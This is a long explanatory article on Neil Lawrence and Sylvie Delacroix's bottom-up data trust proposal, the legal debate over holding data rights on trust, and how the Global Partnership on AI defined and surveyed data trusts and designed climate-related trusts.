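# Neil Lawrence, the Global Partnership on AI and the international spread of data trusts

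## The data trust that Neil Lawrence and Sylvie Delacroix proposed

A data trust is a proposed institution for managing data about people. These people pool their legal rights over the data, such as the right to see it or demand its erasure. Independent trustees use the pooled rights on their behalf, mainly to negotiate with the companies and public bodies that hold the data. Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist, suggested the idea in 2016 and developed it with Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, in a 2019 paper. In 2021 the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative, took up the idea in its own wording.

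Lawrence has worked on machine-learning models for more than twenty years, according to *Neil Lawrence*, a profile from ai@cam, the Cambridge AI programme he leads. He spent three years as Amazon's director of machine learning in Cambridge. He is the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge appoints first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning*, and a gift from DeepMind supports the chair.

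### The problem Lawrence saw

Lawrence's example in 2016 was the Royal Free, a London hospital that had shared the records of up to 1.6 million patients with DeepMind, which would later support his chair. The hospital relied on implied consent and had no obligation to tell the patients. Lawrence thought the medical benefits could be real, but he could find nobody in the deal whose only job was to look after the patients. The clinicians, for instance, had research careers to think about. In *Data trusts could allay our privacy fears* (Guardian, 2016), he called such arrangements "data feudalism".

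Lawrence had made the general point a few days earlier in *Data trusts* (2016), a post on his blog Inverse Probability. Data protection law gives people rights against a "data controller", the organisation that decides what happens to their data. Lawrence argued that such law is powerless once controllers are so large that people cannot hold them to account. A national regulator has little power over servers abroad, and Europe had taken about twenty years to replace its previous data protection rules.

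Lawrence modelled his remedy on Victorian land societies. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to men who owned freehold land, and people who could not afford a plot formed societies that bought large tracts and divided them among their members. Lawrence wanted people to pool their data, which is worth little individually, and bargain as a group. The idea came from conversations with a barrister, Jonathan Price, in early 2015.

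Three years later, Delacroix and Lawrence gave a fuller account of the harm in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019). People leak data all day, and any single fact about them may be trivial. Together the facts make a detailed picture, which organisations use to make many small decisions, few of them worth a lawsuit. In his 2016 Guardian article, Lawrence had written of respecting "a form of data ownership rights", but in the 2019 paper he and Delacroix reject ownership as an answer. They compare rights over data to those of a riverbank owner, whose use of the water depends on everyone upstream and downstream. They add that very few people have the time or knowledge to police what they supposedly own.

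### From an ordinary trust to a data trust

A legal trust separates control of an asset from the benefit of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021), which Lawrence and Delacroix helped to write as members of a working group, gives the usual account of how trusts began. A landowner leaving on crusade would transfer his estate to a caretaker, then return to find the caretaker claiming the land. The Courts of Chancery sided with the crusaders. In modern terms, the landowner is the settlor, who places something in trust; the caretaker is the trustee, who holds it; and the beneficiary is whoever the trustee must serve. A valid trust needs a clear intention to create one, a defined subject matter and specified beneficiaries.

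The 2019 proposal puts data rights where the estate used to be. It would run roughly like this:

1. People who want similar things from their data found a trust, or join one whose terms they like. The terms say who may use the data and for what. One trust might favour medical research, another might go for financial return or for as little risk as possible.
2. They place their data rights in the trust. In Europe these are chiefly the rights of access, erasure and portability (moving data to another service) under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.
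3. Independent trustees exercise those rights and negotiate with data controllers, so that consent becomes a matter of collective terms. The data itself can stay where it is.
4. A member whose views change moves to another trust.

In the proposed trusts, the settlor and beneficiary are usually the same person. But a genome also reveals things about relatives, so Lawrence and Delacroix imagine a family trust into which a parent places genetic data for the children's benefit.

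Delacroix and Lawrence set four conditions. Starting a new trust must be easy, since otherwise people will have little choice of trust. Members' data must be secure, and because few people know how to build secure systems, Delacroix and Lawrence expect many trusts to rent storage from commercial suppliers. The data must also be portable between computer systems, so that trustees can send it to organisations they approve of, and erasable, so that trustees can remove it from organisations they disapprove of.

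The trust's bargaining power depends on the rights to portability and erasure, which European law only partly provided in 2019. The right to erasure had exceptions, including one for a controller's overriding "legitimate interest". The right to portability covered only data that a person had "provided", and only where the controller relied on consent or a contract. The right of access was broader, but a controller had a month to respond and could choose the format, while Lawrence and Delacroix wanted computers to exchange requests and responses in milliseconds. They cite a study in which a substantial proportion of the organisations that researchers queried did not comply even with this law, and some large ones reported that they had never received an access request.

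### Why loyalty and not just care

A trustee owes a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty of undivided loyalty to another person. Ordinary negligence law is less demanding and makes a defendant liable for failing to take reasonable care against reasonably foreseeable harm. Delacroix and Lawrence think this is too weak for personal data, perhaps because they see harm as building up from thousands of disclosures that each looked harmless. A data holder could defend every one of those disclosures as reasonable.

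Trustees may take a fee for their work but may not otherwise profit from the trust. When a beneficiary brings a claim, the burden of proof also shifts to the trustees, who have to show that they pursued the beneficiaries' interests with impartiality, prudence, transparency and undivided loyalty. A court can intervene to enforce the trust against them. This is an advantage over a contract, but it only helps a member who suspects that something has gone wrong. The Ada Lovelace Institute left open how beneficiaries would monitor trustees' judgement or spot a fault in a complicated data deal.

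### An example: supermarket receipts

Diet researchers have traditionally asked people what they eat, and people misreport it, giving answers closer to what they think they should eat. Supermarkets' loyalty-card records are better evidence, but researchers have made little use of them because the terms cardholders accept do not normally provide for medical research.

Delacroix and Lawrence suggest that a trust could settle the matter in advance. A shopper joins a trust whose terms release purchase records for medical research, perhaps only to health professionals and with stated safeguards. The trustees use her right to data portability, along with those of the other members, to request records from each supermarket chain. A research team then negotiates with one set of trustees and gets records from several loyalty schemes, without going back to each shopper for consent. The trustees check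 that the team keeps to the terms.

These rights have limits. The supermarket would transfer her list of purchases, but probably not the profile it had inferred from them, since Delacroix and Lawrence accept that individual rights shrink as a company's processing adds more to the data. If she later changed her mind, the researchers could refuse to erase her records where erasure would seriously impair the study. A loyalty card also often records what a whole household bought, so her choice to share its data may release information about her family's diet as well as her own.

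### Neighbouring ideas

Jack Balkin, an American constitutional lawyer, wants governments to use economic and tax incentives to persuade the companies that already hold the data to become "information fiduciaries". Their duties would be "not too broad", because broad duties might stop them making any money from the data. Delacroix and Lawrence see this proviso as the flaw, because a company cannot owe undivided loyalty to its users while it owes its shareholders the most profitable use of those users' data. They compare it to a doctor who earns commission on the drugs she prescribes. They add that the scheme protects only people who have a contract with the company, which leaves out anyone whose data it obtained in another way. Balkin later tried to cover those people through the law of nuisance, by making companies bear the social costs of their algorithms, but Delacroix and Lawrence doubt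 that anyone could quantify those costs.

Both sides agree that a fiduciary can earn a living, as doctors and lawyers do. The source of the money matters, though, and a data trust can also face a conflict of interest. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that a trust which charges organisations for access to data may start to worry about its own viability and performance. This conflict is a milder form of the one that Delacroix and Lawrence think defeats Balkin's proposal. They hope for a mix of public and private initiatives, but their 2019 paper doesn't settle how trusts would be funded.

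The phrase "data trust" already had a different meaning in British policy. In 2017 Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, in a review for the UK government, recommended data trusts as a way to move data from organisations that hold it to organisations that want to build AI with it. Lau, Penner and Wong (2020), in *The Basics of Private and Public Data Trusts*, quote the review's definition, "a set of relationships underpinned by a repeatable framework", and its statement that a data trust is "not a legal entity or institution". The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, then explored the approach with the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, and the ODI says that its data trusts "are not legal trusts". Delacroix and Lawrence use the phrase to mean a bottom-up legal trust, in which the people whom the data describes set the terms. ODI's *Data trusts in 2020* acknowledges that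 their proposal has a different purpose. Participants at a Cambridge workshop that Delacroix and Lawrence co-organised were worried by the looser usage. The workshop note, the Alan Turing Institute and Jesus College Intellectual Forum's *Data Trusts* (2019), warns of "trust-washing", the use of the name for systems that give the public no meaningful say.

Data cooperatives most closely resemble the proposed data trust. Members own and run a cooperative jointly, with an equal stake and an equal say. Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledge that a data trust could operate in much the same way if its terms required the trustees to consult members continuously. But the trustees would also owe fiduciary duties that a court could enforce. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that cooperatives often rely on corporate or contractual mechanisms instead, and that those who run them may need to advance every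 member's interests at once or reach consensus before they act.

### Can anyone hold data on trust?

In 2019 the ODI published a legal report that it had commissioned from Queen Mary University of London and two law firms, BPE Solicitors and Pinsent Masons, whom ODI's *Data trusts* lists as its authors. They concluded that trust law was the wrong structure. Their central argument went:

1. The subject matter of a trust must be property.
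2. Data is not property in the sense that trust law requires.
3. So data cannot form the basis of a trust in any legal system that has trusts.

Delacroix and Lawrence can accept the second premise. English courts have declined to treat information as property, for example in a 1978 case about the contents of an exam paper. They dispute the first premise, arguing that whatever a trustee holds is a right. Even a trustee of land holds a right to the land. The point is clearer with a bank account, which trustees often hold and which is only a right to payment from the bank. A data trust would hold its members' rights under the GDPR, so it would not matter whether the data is anyone's property.

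Ben McFarlane, a trusts scholar acknowledged in the 2019 paper for his comments, explained the flaw in the lawyers' argument in the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's *Data Trusts and Defining Property*. Whether something counts as property depends on the legal question. If A owes B £100 under a contract, B's right to the money is not property for deciding whether a stranger who interferes with it is automatically liable to B, but it is property for deciding whether B can hold it on trust for someone else. So a ruling that data is not property for the first purpose does not determine whether it can be held on trust. McFarlane thought that a bare liberty, such as being free to walk down the street, probably cannot be the subject of a trust, because no one owes a matching duty. GDPR rights do match duties that data controllers owe.

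The commissioned lawyers had two further objections, which Lau and colleagues quote and answer. The first was that trustees must serve the beneficiaries, not the wider public, unless the trust is charitable, and that charity law would suit only a minority of data trusts. Lau and colleagues reply that useful research already counts as a charitable purpose, under the heading of education. The second objection was that trustees may not profit from their position, which would put off companies that hold data. Lau and colleagues answer that a trustee can also be a beneficiary, and that the rule forbids only unauthorised profits.

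The replies on the property question seem right. The objection about profit mostly shows that the two sides had different institutions in mind. The ODI's lawyers were asking whether companies that held data would agree to be trustees, but Delacroix and Lawrence did not want those companies as trustees.

### Who may exercise the rights

If a data trust consists of rights, its trustees must be able to exercise them. Delacroix and Lawrence conceded that the GDPR, as it stood, did not let people authorise someone else to exercise their rights of access, erasure and portability. Article 80 lets a person mandate a non-profit body to complain to a regulator or go to court for them, and in some circumstances to claim compensation, but it does not mention the three rights a data trust would depend on. Delacroix and Lawrence thought that legislators would have to allow people to delegate these rights.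 They doubted that EU law would prevent a member state from doing so, since controllers' obligations would not grow. They added that the contractual and corporate structures in the ODI's report faced the same obstacle. McFarlane called the transfer of these rights to a trustee "a big 'if'".

The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a way round this that McFarlane had suggested by 2021. The member keeps the right but declares that she holds it on trust for the data trustee, who must use the benefit of it according to the trust's terms. The suggestion builds on an English case in which the court accepted a trust over contractual rights that their holder could not transfer. The Data Trusts Initiative, the programme that Lawrence and Delacroix set up to develop the idea, also maintained in a 2021 response to an EU consultation that a data trust need not require any transfer of rights. The workaround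 looks sound as trust law, but it is less clear that it would oblige a company to answer a trustee's letter, since the member still holds the right against the company. Later legislation on this point differs from country to country.

### Joining and leaving

Even with legal support, trustees would need members. Delacroix and Lawrence expected interest to be low because many people do not know how much data companies passively collect about them. The people most likely to join already understand the risks, so a data trust might strengthen only the least vulnerable part of the population. The mildest remedy Delacroix and Lawrence suggest is to make large data controllers tell people that data trusts exist. The strongest is to enrol everyone in a publicly funded default trust unless they choose another, following the reasoning behind default pensions, though they urge great caution about the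 paternalism of this. Trustees bargain best when they represent a very large membership, but members can switch freely only if there are many trusts, and the Ada Lovelace Institute could not say how enough competition would emerge.

Leaving a trust is awkward because many smart devices record several people at once, and it can be impossible to separate out the departing member's data. In their 2019 paper, Delacroix and Lawrence leave each trust to write its own rule for this. They also ask how much a fiduciary duty protects members if a trustee who mishandles data cannot afford to compensate them. They consider whether trustees should therefore carry liability insurance, but do not settle who would pay for it.

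## How the Global Partnership on AI adopted and defined data trusts

The idea of a bottom-up data trust reached international policy circles before Delacroix and Lawrence published it in a journal. In December 2018 Element AI, a Canadian company, and Nesta, a British innovation foundation, held a two-day workshop on data trusts, with some funding from Canada's innovation ministry. Delacroix and Lawrence took part, as did the head of digital economy policy at the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation that GPAI joined in 2024. Jack Hardinges of the ODI, who later co-wrote GPAI's survey of data trusts, also took part.

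The workshop started from the ODI's definition. According to the white paper that followed, Element AI and Nesta's *Data Trusts* (2019), a data trust needed a clear purpose, a legal structure with trustees, some rights over the data, a way of making decisions, a plan for sharing benefits and lasting funding. The trust did not have to be set up by the people the data describes. But the white paper also explains the bottom-up proposal and reports that participants agreed a range of trusts with different terms could let people choose one that suited their views on privacy.

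### From Paris to Cambridge

In October 2019, AI researchers and policymakers met in Paris for the Global Forum on AI for Humanity. The G7 countries had just decided to set up GPAI, and the conference announcement, *Global Forum on AI for Humanity*, described the event as GPAI's "formal launch pad", which was expected to inform the agenda of its working groups. Delacroix sat on the programme committee. She then co-wrote the data governance chapter of the book that came out of the forum with Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, and Jessica Montgomery of Cambridge.

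That chapter, *Democratising the Digital Revolution* (2021), argues that top-down legal limits on data use cannot by themselves create the conditions for sharing data well. People also need bargaining power, which they can get by pooling what they have, as members of the Victorian land societies did. The chapter credits discussions between Lawrence, a European Commission official, a computer scientist from California and Nigel Shadbolt, who co-founded the ODI. It still places data trusts under trust law, but it describes people pooling "data – or data rights", which is looser than the 2019 proposal to pool rights. GPAI later used almost the same phrase. Delacroix and colleagues dated their text 30 June 2020, the same month GPAI began work.

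Montgomery and three contributors to other chapters of the book later worked with GPAI's Data Governance Working Group, though none of this proves that the chapter put data trusts on GPAI's agenda.

On 21 October 2020 the University of Cambridge announced the Data Trusts Initiative, co-chaired by Lawrence and Delacroix and supported by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy. Lawrence wanted it to move the debate "from concept to real-world application". The Initiative offered its first research grants that December, according to the university's news page. Its *Developing a data trusts research agenda* (2021) records that it was funding seven research projects by June 2021.

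On 28 January 2021 the Initiative held a workshop on how different countries were approaching data trusts. The resulting paper, *Data trusts: international perspectives on the development of data institutions* (2021), criticises the co-opting of the term. It gives the example of Sidewalk Labs, a developer in Toronto, which planned an "urban data trust" to govern data collected across a new waterfront district. The plan took little account of residents' worries about surveillance and consent. The Initiative's definition calls for pooled data rights, independent stewardship, fiduciary responsibilities, institutional safeguards and a capacity for collective action. The paper adds that other legal frameworks could serve a similar purpose where common-law trusts are unavailable. So the idea's promoters had accepted that a data trust might not be a legal trust everywhere before GPAI produced its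 definition.

### Who the Working Group was

Fourteen countries and the European Union launched GPAI in June 2020 to support research and practical projects on AI. Its members shared a commitment to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Experts did the work in groups, including the Data Governance Working Group. The *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2021) lists 34 members of the group and five observers. Most came from universities and research institutes, and others from non-profits or companies such as Hitachi. A few worked for public bodies, including Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Poland's digital ministry.

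Even the officials took part as experts. The report gives the experts' personal opinions, which are not necessarily those of their employers, GPAI, the OECD or any member country. GPAI described the group's text on data trusts as "the first international consensus statement" on the subject, but the consensus was among the experts and did not bind any government.

Lawrence was a UK member of the group, whose co-chairs were Jeni Tennison of the ODI and Maja Bogataj Jančič, founder of the Intellectual Property Institute in Slovenia. In early 2021 the group published a research agenda with seven project outlines. Two projects drawn from them went ahead, one on data justice and one on data trusts. Lawrence led the data trusts project jointly with Seongtak Oh, a vice-president of South Korea's National Information Society Agency. They had a committee of eighteen, including both co-chairs, and collaborated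 with the Data Trusts Initiative. Montgomery joined from the Initiative as an invited specialist, but Delacroix was not a member of the group. Lawrence's Cambridge research group, ML@CL, describes its part as expert input to scope the programme.

### The definition, clause by clause

The project began with the question of what separates data trusts from other data institutions. The group answered it in its consensus statement of July 2021, which GPAI announced in a post entitled *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*. The project's main report has the same title and uses a definition based on the statement.

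Under that definition, a data trust is a form of data stewardship that helps "data producers to pool their data (or data rights)" and negotiate terms collectively with "potential data users". Independent trustees with fiduciary duties oversee this within a framework of technical, legal and policy measures intended to make data easier to use and guard against misuse. The report describes the definition as "aligned with" Lawrence and Delacroix's concept. This is fair with regard to its purpose, but on several points the definition allows institutions that the 2019 paper would exclude.

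GPAI's definition refers to "data producers", whereas in 2019 the members of a trust were data subjects, the people whom the data is about. "Producer" is more ambiguous, because a patient and a hospital both have some claim to have produced a medical record. The July post makes the intention clearer by describing individuals or groups choosing how others use data "that is about them". But the definition omits that phrase, and some respondents to GPAI's survey questioned the word "producer".

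Delacroix and Lawrence wanted people to pool rights. GPAI's wording, "their data (or data rights)", also covers an organisation that only stores its members' data. Such an organisation may be useful, but it brings back the property question that the 2019 design avoided, and it may have no power over copies of the data held elsewhere.

The reference to "potential data users" may be the least noticed change in the definition. In 2019, trustees were to negotiate with data controllers, which already hold people's data. A potential user wants access it does not yet have. The definition therefore better fits a trust that supplies data than one that restrains organisations already holding a lot of it. The July post does include "re-balancing power asymmetries" among the aims of a data trust, but only after data-driven innovation, and Lawrence and Oh's introduction to the report opens with AI's need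 for data.

GPAI's definition kept the strictest part of the proposal, "independent trustees, with fiduciary duties", but left out the legal trust that was supposed to supply those duties. It does not specify which law the duties arise from or to whom trustees owe them. This matters in practice because company directors have fiduciary duties too, but in English law they normally owe them to the company, whose interests can diverge from those of the people in its database. The July post partly fills the gap by requiring trustees to act in the interests of the trust's members. Whether members could enforce this in court, with the burden of proof on the trustees, would depend on national law.

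The omission was probably deliberate, or at least convenient. A definition that required an English-style trust would have excluded many of the group members' home countries, and the Initiative had already suggested a way around this in its January paper.

The wording also varied. When the Open Data Institute announced its part in the research, it quoted a version in which negotiation works "through independent trustees who are bound by strong fiduciary duties". The survey gave respondents this stronger version. Elsewhere, the report uses a version in which trustees provide "oversight", so it is less clear that they do the negotiating. Neither version includes the term "bottom-up", although the July post treats bottom-up engagement as a distinctive feature of data trusts. Both versions also omit the choice between competing trusts that Delacroix and Lawrence wanted.

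### Five functions become six

The July post turns the idea into a list of jobs. A data trust must:

1. give a group of people a platform for setting the terms of data use, which form the trust's constitution;
2. appoint expert trustees to look after the trust's assets;
3. bind the trustees, through strong fiduciary responsibilities, to act in the members' interests;
4. negotiate the use of the assets on the agreed terms;
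5. set up safeguards and oversight to prevent misuse, with remedies if someone breaches the terms.

The survey that GPAI commissioned asked projects about six functions rather than five. The additional function, listed first, is to provide a platform for people to pool data. In GPAI's interim report of November 2021, Lawrence and Oh list five functions in a footnote to their introduction but refer to "six core data trust functions" in the text.

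The survey also replaced the July post's "assets" with "the data" when describing what trustees look after and negotiate over. A trust's assets could include legal rights, so a trust made of those rights would fit the original list. A project could perform all six functions on the survey's list without ever making an access, erasure or portability request for a member. A high score on the survey is therefore weaker evidence that a project resembles a Delacroix–Lawrence trust than it first appears.

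### Who wrote the report and who paid for it

Astha Kapoor and Soujanya Sridharan of the Aapti Institute, a research firm in Bangalore, wrote the survey half of the GPAI report with Jack Hardinges and Joe Massey of the ODI. Aapti produced the legal review alone. Lawrence and Oh signed only the introduction, and the Working Group contributed advice. GPAI released the interim version for consultation at its Paris summit in November 2021. *Creating real-world data trusts* (Montgomery, Lawrence and Oh, 2022) announced the publication of the finished reports on 14 February 2022.

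GPAI paid for the research through its Montreal centre, CEIMIA, which provided seed funding for the group's projects. The UK government's Office for AI, which had earlier worked with the ODI on data trusts, added what the co-chairs called "significant additional funding". The following year GPAI (2022) also reported money from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which employed a member of the data trusts committee.

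The people and organisations involved were closely connected. Lawrence was now leading an inquiry into data trusts, his own idea. Tennison co-chaired the group that commissioned the report, sat on the project's committee, and was a vice-president of one of the two contractors. The McGovern Foundation, which supported Lawrence and Delacroix's Initiative, also funded the Open Data Institute's work on data institutions.

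According to the July post, an "independent evaluation panel" helped GPAI choose Aapti and the ODI, but the post does not name the panel's members. If the panel was as independent as GPAI says, it addresses the concern that Tennison's employer won the work through her position, but not the concern that people who had spent years promoting data trusts also decided what counted as one and what to ask about them.

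This should not be overstated. The ODI did not simply follow Lawrence, since its own lawyers had rejected trust law in 2019. The survey also found no project that delivered every function through a single organisation, a result that promoters would not have wanted. Such findings deserve more confidence than the introduction's remarks about "growing consensus", because the experts who wrote the definition had an obvious interest in its acceptance.

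### GPAI joins the OECD

In mid-2024 GPAI and the OECD combined their work on AI in a single partnership, which kept the GPAI name. The OECD's website now hosts the older reports. Its page on the *Working Group on Data Governance* warns that member countries did not approve them and that readers should not take them as those countries' positions.

The same page shows that the group's membership and projects have changed. Its co-chairs are Bertrand Monthubert, who had served on the data trusts committee, and Shameek Kundu, who had served on the one for data justice. Bogataj Jančič is still listed as an expert, but Lawrence, Oh and Tennison are not. The projects listed as "current" are those for 2024, which cover algorithmic transparency in government, rights over co-generated data, and governments as providers of data for AI. None is about data trusts, and the newest reports connected with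 them date from October 2023. The OECD's page on the data trusts project is dated 15 May 2025, but that is when it re-posted the text, which comes from Lawrence and Oh's introduction to the 2021 interim report.

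## Whether any working project met the definition

GPAI published its definition of a data trust in July 2021 and then looked for projects that met it. That August, Aapti and the ODI sent a survey to around 100 people who ran relevant projects or worked on data stewardship. They also circulated it through newsletters, social media and the Working Group, and some respondents passed it on. In a public call, the ODI asked for people who were building or running data trusts "or a similar initiative", along with academics and campaigners. The researchers received 45 responses, 22 from practitioners with their own projects and 23 from experts.

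### What the respondents said

Most respondents (82%) agreed with GPAI's definition, which would be 37 people if all 45 answered the question. *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* records objections, mostly about trustees. One respondent wanted the definition to specify whom the trustees serve, and others wanted it to name the legal mechanism that would create the trustees' fiduciary duties. Some thought the definition was too demanding for any real project to meet, and one saw no need for an independent trustee.

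Respondents had trouble naming an actual data trust. Some said they knew of none, and some gave hypothetical examples, including those in Delacroix and Lawrence's 2019 paper. Others named real projects, such as Swash, which lets people sell data about their web browsing. None of these projects appeared to have independent trustees with fiduciary duties.

The practitioners ticked which of the six functions their own projects performed. They claimed between four and five on average, with answers ranging from one to all six. Appointing expert trustees was the rarest, and the other five were about equally common. Oddly, this means that more practitioners apparently reported binding trustees with strong fiduciary duties than appointing expert ones. Perhaps some were thinking of company directors or overstated what their projects did. The experts were less positive about the projects they had come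 across. Two thirds had frequently seen a platform for pooling data, but they had rarely seen the other five functions.

Half of the projects had 1,000 members or fewer, and 80% were less than five years old or not yet running. Most depended on philanthropy, public funding or private investment. They were usually limited companies, foundations or non-profits, and only one respondent mentioned looking into trust law. A few projects hoped to replace trustees with a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single party controls.

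### Seven candidates

Seven practitioners claimed all six functions. The researchers ruled out six of them quickly:

- One respondent had not named the project.
- PLACE, which handles mapping data, and the Donate your Data Foundation were not yet active.
- Sightline Innovation and PolyPoly developed technology for data trusts.
- DataYogi preferred not to define itself as a data trust.

That left Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps people get hold of the data their employers collect about them. It was already looking after data for gig workers, who find jobs through apps such as Uber. The researchers found clear evidence on its website that it pooled data, set terms, negotiated over use and had safeguards against misuse. They did not count it because they could not establish whether it had trustees or, if so, whether they owed fiduciary duties to the workers. When they asked, Worker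 Info Exchange agreed with this assessment and said it was exploring whether it could become a data trust.

Some of these exclusions are stronger than others. The researchers could not check an unnamed project, and a project that has not started may qualify later. DataYogi's exclusion is the weakest, because GPAI defined data trusts by what they do, and an organisation can meet that definition even if it dislikes the label. The survey therefore shows that nobody could confirm a working data trust among the respondents, but it doesn't quite rule one out.

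The sample is too small and self-selected to show how widely people accept GPAI's definition, and the response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the survey. The researchers noted that 37 of the 45 respondents were in Europe or North America and took this as a sign that interest in data trusts was concentrated there, perhaps because of those regions' data protection laws. That may be right, but one of the two organisations recruiting respondents was British, which alone could explain much of the pattern.

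The survey is more useful as a search for a single working example. It went to people who were likely to know of a data trust and had good reason to mention one. Aapti had also catalogued more than 100 bottom-up projects in separate work. A qualifying trust could have existed outside these circles, but it probably wasn't well known.

### Three projects that ran without trustees

The research team wanted its case studies to cover mature projects in which members decided together how others could use their data. It chose three that had not answered the survey, because they met these criteria better than any of the projects that had. All three were operating in 2021, and none was a data trust under GPAI's definition.

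Driver's Seat, a cooperative founded in Colorado in 2019, came closest to the delegation that Delacroix and Lawrence had in mind. Rideshare and delivery drivers shared their data through an app, which showed them how to earn more. The cooperative also sold aggregated data to local governments and transport agencies. Its board approved every sale, and workers held at least 51% of the seats and were entitled to at least 51% of the profits. Individual drivers kept only the right to withdraw their consent. Driver's Seat pooled data, set terms, negotiated with data users and had safeguards such as anonymisation. It lacked independent trustees, since most of its decision-makers were elected from among the drivers, and the case study contains no mention of a fiduciary duty to the individual driver.

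MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative, stores its users' health data and lets them contribute it to medical research. A research proposal must first pass an ethics board. It then goes to the general assembly, where each member has one vote and a simple majority decides. If the proposal passes, researchers receive data only from users who agree to take part in that project. MIDATA has a platform, collective terms and elaborate safeguards, but its ethics board does not hold users' rights or bargain on their behalf as a trustee would.

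Open Humans, an American non-profit, had 12,364 members in September 2021. They stored personal data on its platform and each decided, project by project, whether to share it. Any member could propose a study or join the public review of a proposal, which could lead to the proposal's removal from the platform. This gave members a form of collective oversight, but they did not negotiate as a group, and Open Humans had no trustees.

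Fiduciary duties would matter most at Driver's Seat, because its members had handed over the most control. A majority of drivers might approve a sale that hurt a minority, such as those working in one part of a city. A trustee would have to treat the beneficiaries impartially and, if challenged, prove it. Members of Open Humans needed this protection less because they judged each request themselves, but a data trust is supposed to relieve people of that work. MIDATA's members had help from the ethics board, though they still had to vote and then consent.

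### The argument over a strict definition

Some of the experts surveyed were almost impatient to see a working data trust, and a few said the concept had become "somewhat of a fantasy". Others worried that something that existed only as a concept would draw interest away from similar projects that already worked. There was also doubt about whether the public wanted data trusts, since most of the demand seemed to come from experts.

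The objection is fair, especially from a funder's point of view. A funder who insisted on fiduciary trustees in 2021 would have turned down all three case studies and could have funded only plans.

There are still good reasons to keep the definition strict. Independent trustees with fiduciary duties distinguish a data trust from a cooperative or a well-run non-profit, and without them the term adds little. A looser definition would also have let GPAI announce several successful data trusts in 2021 while leaving the main part of Delacroix and Lawrence's proposal untested. The working alternatives do not show that fiduciary duties are unnecessary, because these duties matter mainly when something goes wrong, and the case studies describe projects that were going well.

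The same two organisations returned to this point in a 2022 study of data trusts and climate change, and concluded that the need for fiduciary trustees "remains to be proven". They suggested that proving it would require a data trust and a similar project without such trustees to both go wrong, so that someone could compare how their members fared, and admitted that this might be a long way off. The courts' long experience of failed trusts and companies in other fields might offer a quicker, though less direct, comparison.

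### Trusts designed for cyclists, farmers and migrants

GPAI had commissioned the climate study to find out whether a data trust could be built for a specific purpose. It came out in March 2022 as a second report, *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, subtitled "Data Trusts in Climate". The team interviewed 17 experts, drew up a list of climate problems and narrowed it to three cases. It then held an online workshop for each case, averaging about twelve participants, and followed up with individual design sessions. Lawrence took part in the work on climate migration.

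The London trust would collect location and movement data from cyclists through an app. Its trustees would decide who could use the data and would press for better cycling routes. In India, a trust would pool data from small farms, partly to give farmers advice suited to their own land. In Peru, a trust would look after interviews and other accounts from Indigenous communities displaced by climate change. The communities could use these accounts to campaign for land rights, and the trustees would probably come from existing Indigenous organisations.

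The team rated each design on eight questions:

| Question | London cyclists | Indian farmers | Displaced communities in Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the community have a reason to form a trust? | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable |
| Can its members help to set up and run one? | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neutral |
| Is there a credible person or group to lead it? | Neutral | Neutral | Favourable |
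| Do users want the data for clear purposes? | Favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable |
| Are there data rights that people could delegate? | Neutral | Unfavourable | Unfavourable |
| Is there a legal form that could create fiduciary duties? | Favourable | Neutral | Neutral |
| Could the trust control the data technically? | Favourable | Neutral | Neutral |
| Is there money to start and sustain it? | Neutral | Unfavourable | Neutral |

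London was clearly the most promising of the three places for a data trust. In India, the team found low digital literacy, poor internet access and no obvious funder, and it could not identify a reason for farmers to form a trust when they had more pressing problems. India also had no data protection law at the time, so farmers had no data rights to delegate. Demand for control over data was stronger in Peru, but the law there on transferring rights was unclear.

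Even London got only a neutral rating on data rights, because nobody had established whether cyclists could delegate their data rights to a trust. The London design largely avoids this problem by collecting new data through the trust's own app. This makes it more practical but a weaker test of the 2019 proposal, in which trustees would use members' rights against organisations that already held their data.

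The way the team chose and tested its cases also favoured London. The ODI already had good connections there, and Aapti had found English law the most suitable for data trusts. The team did not speak directly to London cyclists or to displaced communities in Peru, and it had only limited contact with Indian farmers. It relied on published research and on organisations that work with these groups, such as Transport for London, so the favourable rating for London cyclists' motivation reflects what other people thought cyclists wanted. The lack of direct contact is a serious gap for an institution whose terms are supposed to come from its members. The researchers acknowledged this and recommended more participation over a longer period.

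The researchers also doubted that data trusts would do much for AI. They wrote that even a successful cycling trust would probably grow slowly and might never provide data on the scale AI developers need. They suggested that policymakers also consider other approaches, such as data donation through Mozilla's Common Voice platform and company releases of AI training data. Lawrence and Oh's introduction to the 2021 report, by contrast, had emphasised AI.

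### GPAI turns to "data institutions"

By November 2022 GPAI had renamed the project "Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data institutions", using the wider term for any organisation that stewards data for others. Its report for that year calls data trusts "a novel, experimental approach" among data institutions. It also repeats the climate team's recommendation to consider existing projects that have no fiduciary trustees. GPAI had a plan for the London cycling trust and was still inviting interested parties to explore it.

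The next phase focused on climate migration, although London had scored better. The Working Group chose the Lake Chad Basin, where Nigeria, Niger, Chad and Cameroon meet and where conflict and a shrinking lake had displaced more than 3.2 million people. It planned to consult affected communities and work with them to design a framework for "trustworthy data exchanges". Such a framework can be useful without a data trust, so this phase no longer depended on Lawrence and Delacroix's idea.

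Lawrence and the other two project leaders, Oh and Teki Akuetteh Falconer of the Africa Digital Rights Hub, finished their terms as GPAI experts at the end of 2022. GPAI expected to publish the final report that winter, and the newest reports connected with the project date from October 2023.

### The three pilots

The Data Trusts Initiative was trying to start real trusts. In July 2021 it announced funding for pilots of the bottom-up model, according to the University of Cambridge. Gardner (2022) reported the launch of the first two in March 2022, one in the Devon fishing town of Brixham and the other attached to a Scottish study of pregnancy and childhood. A third, for general-practice (GP) records, appears alongside them in the University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023).

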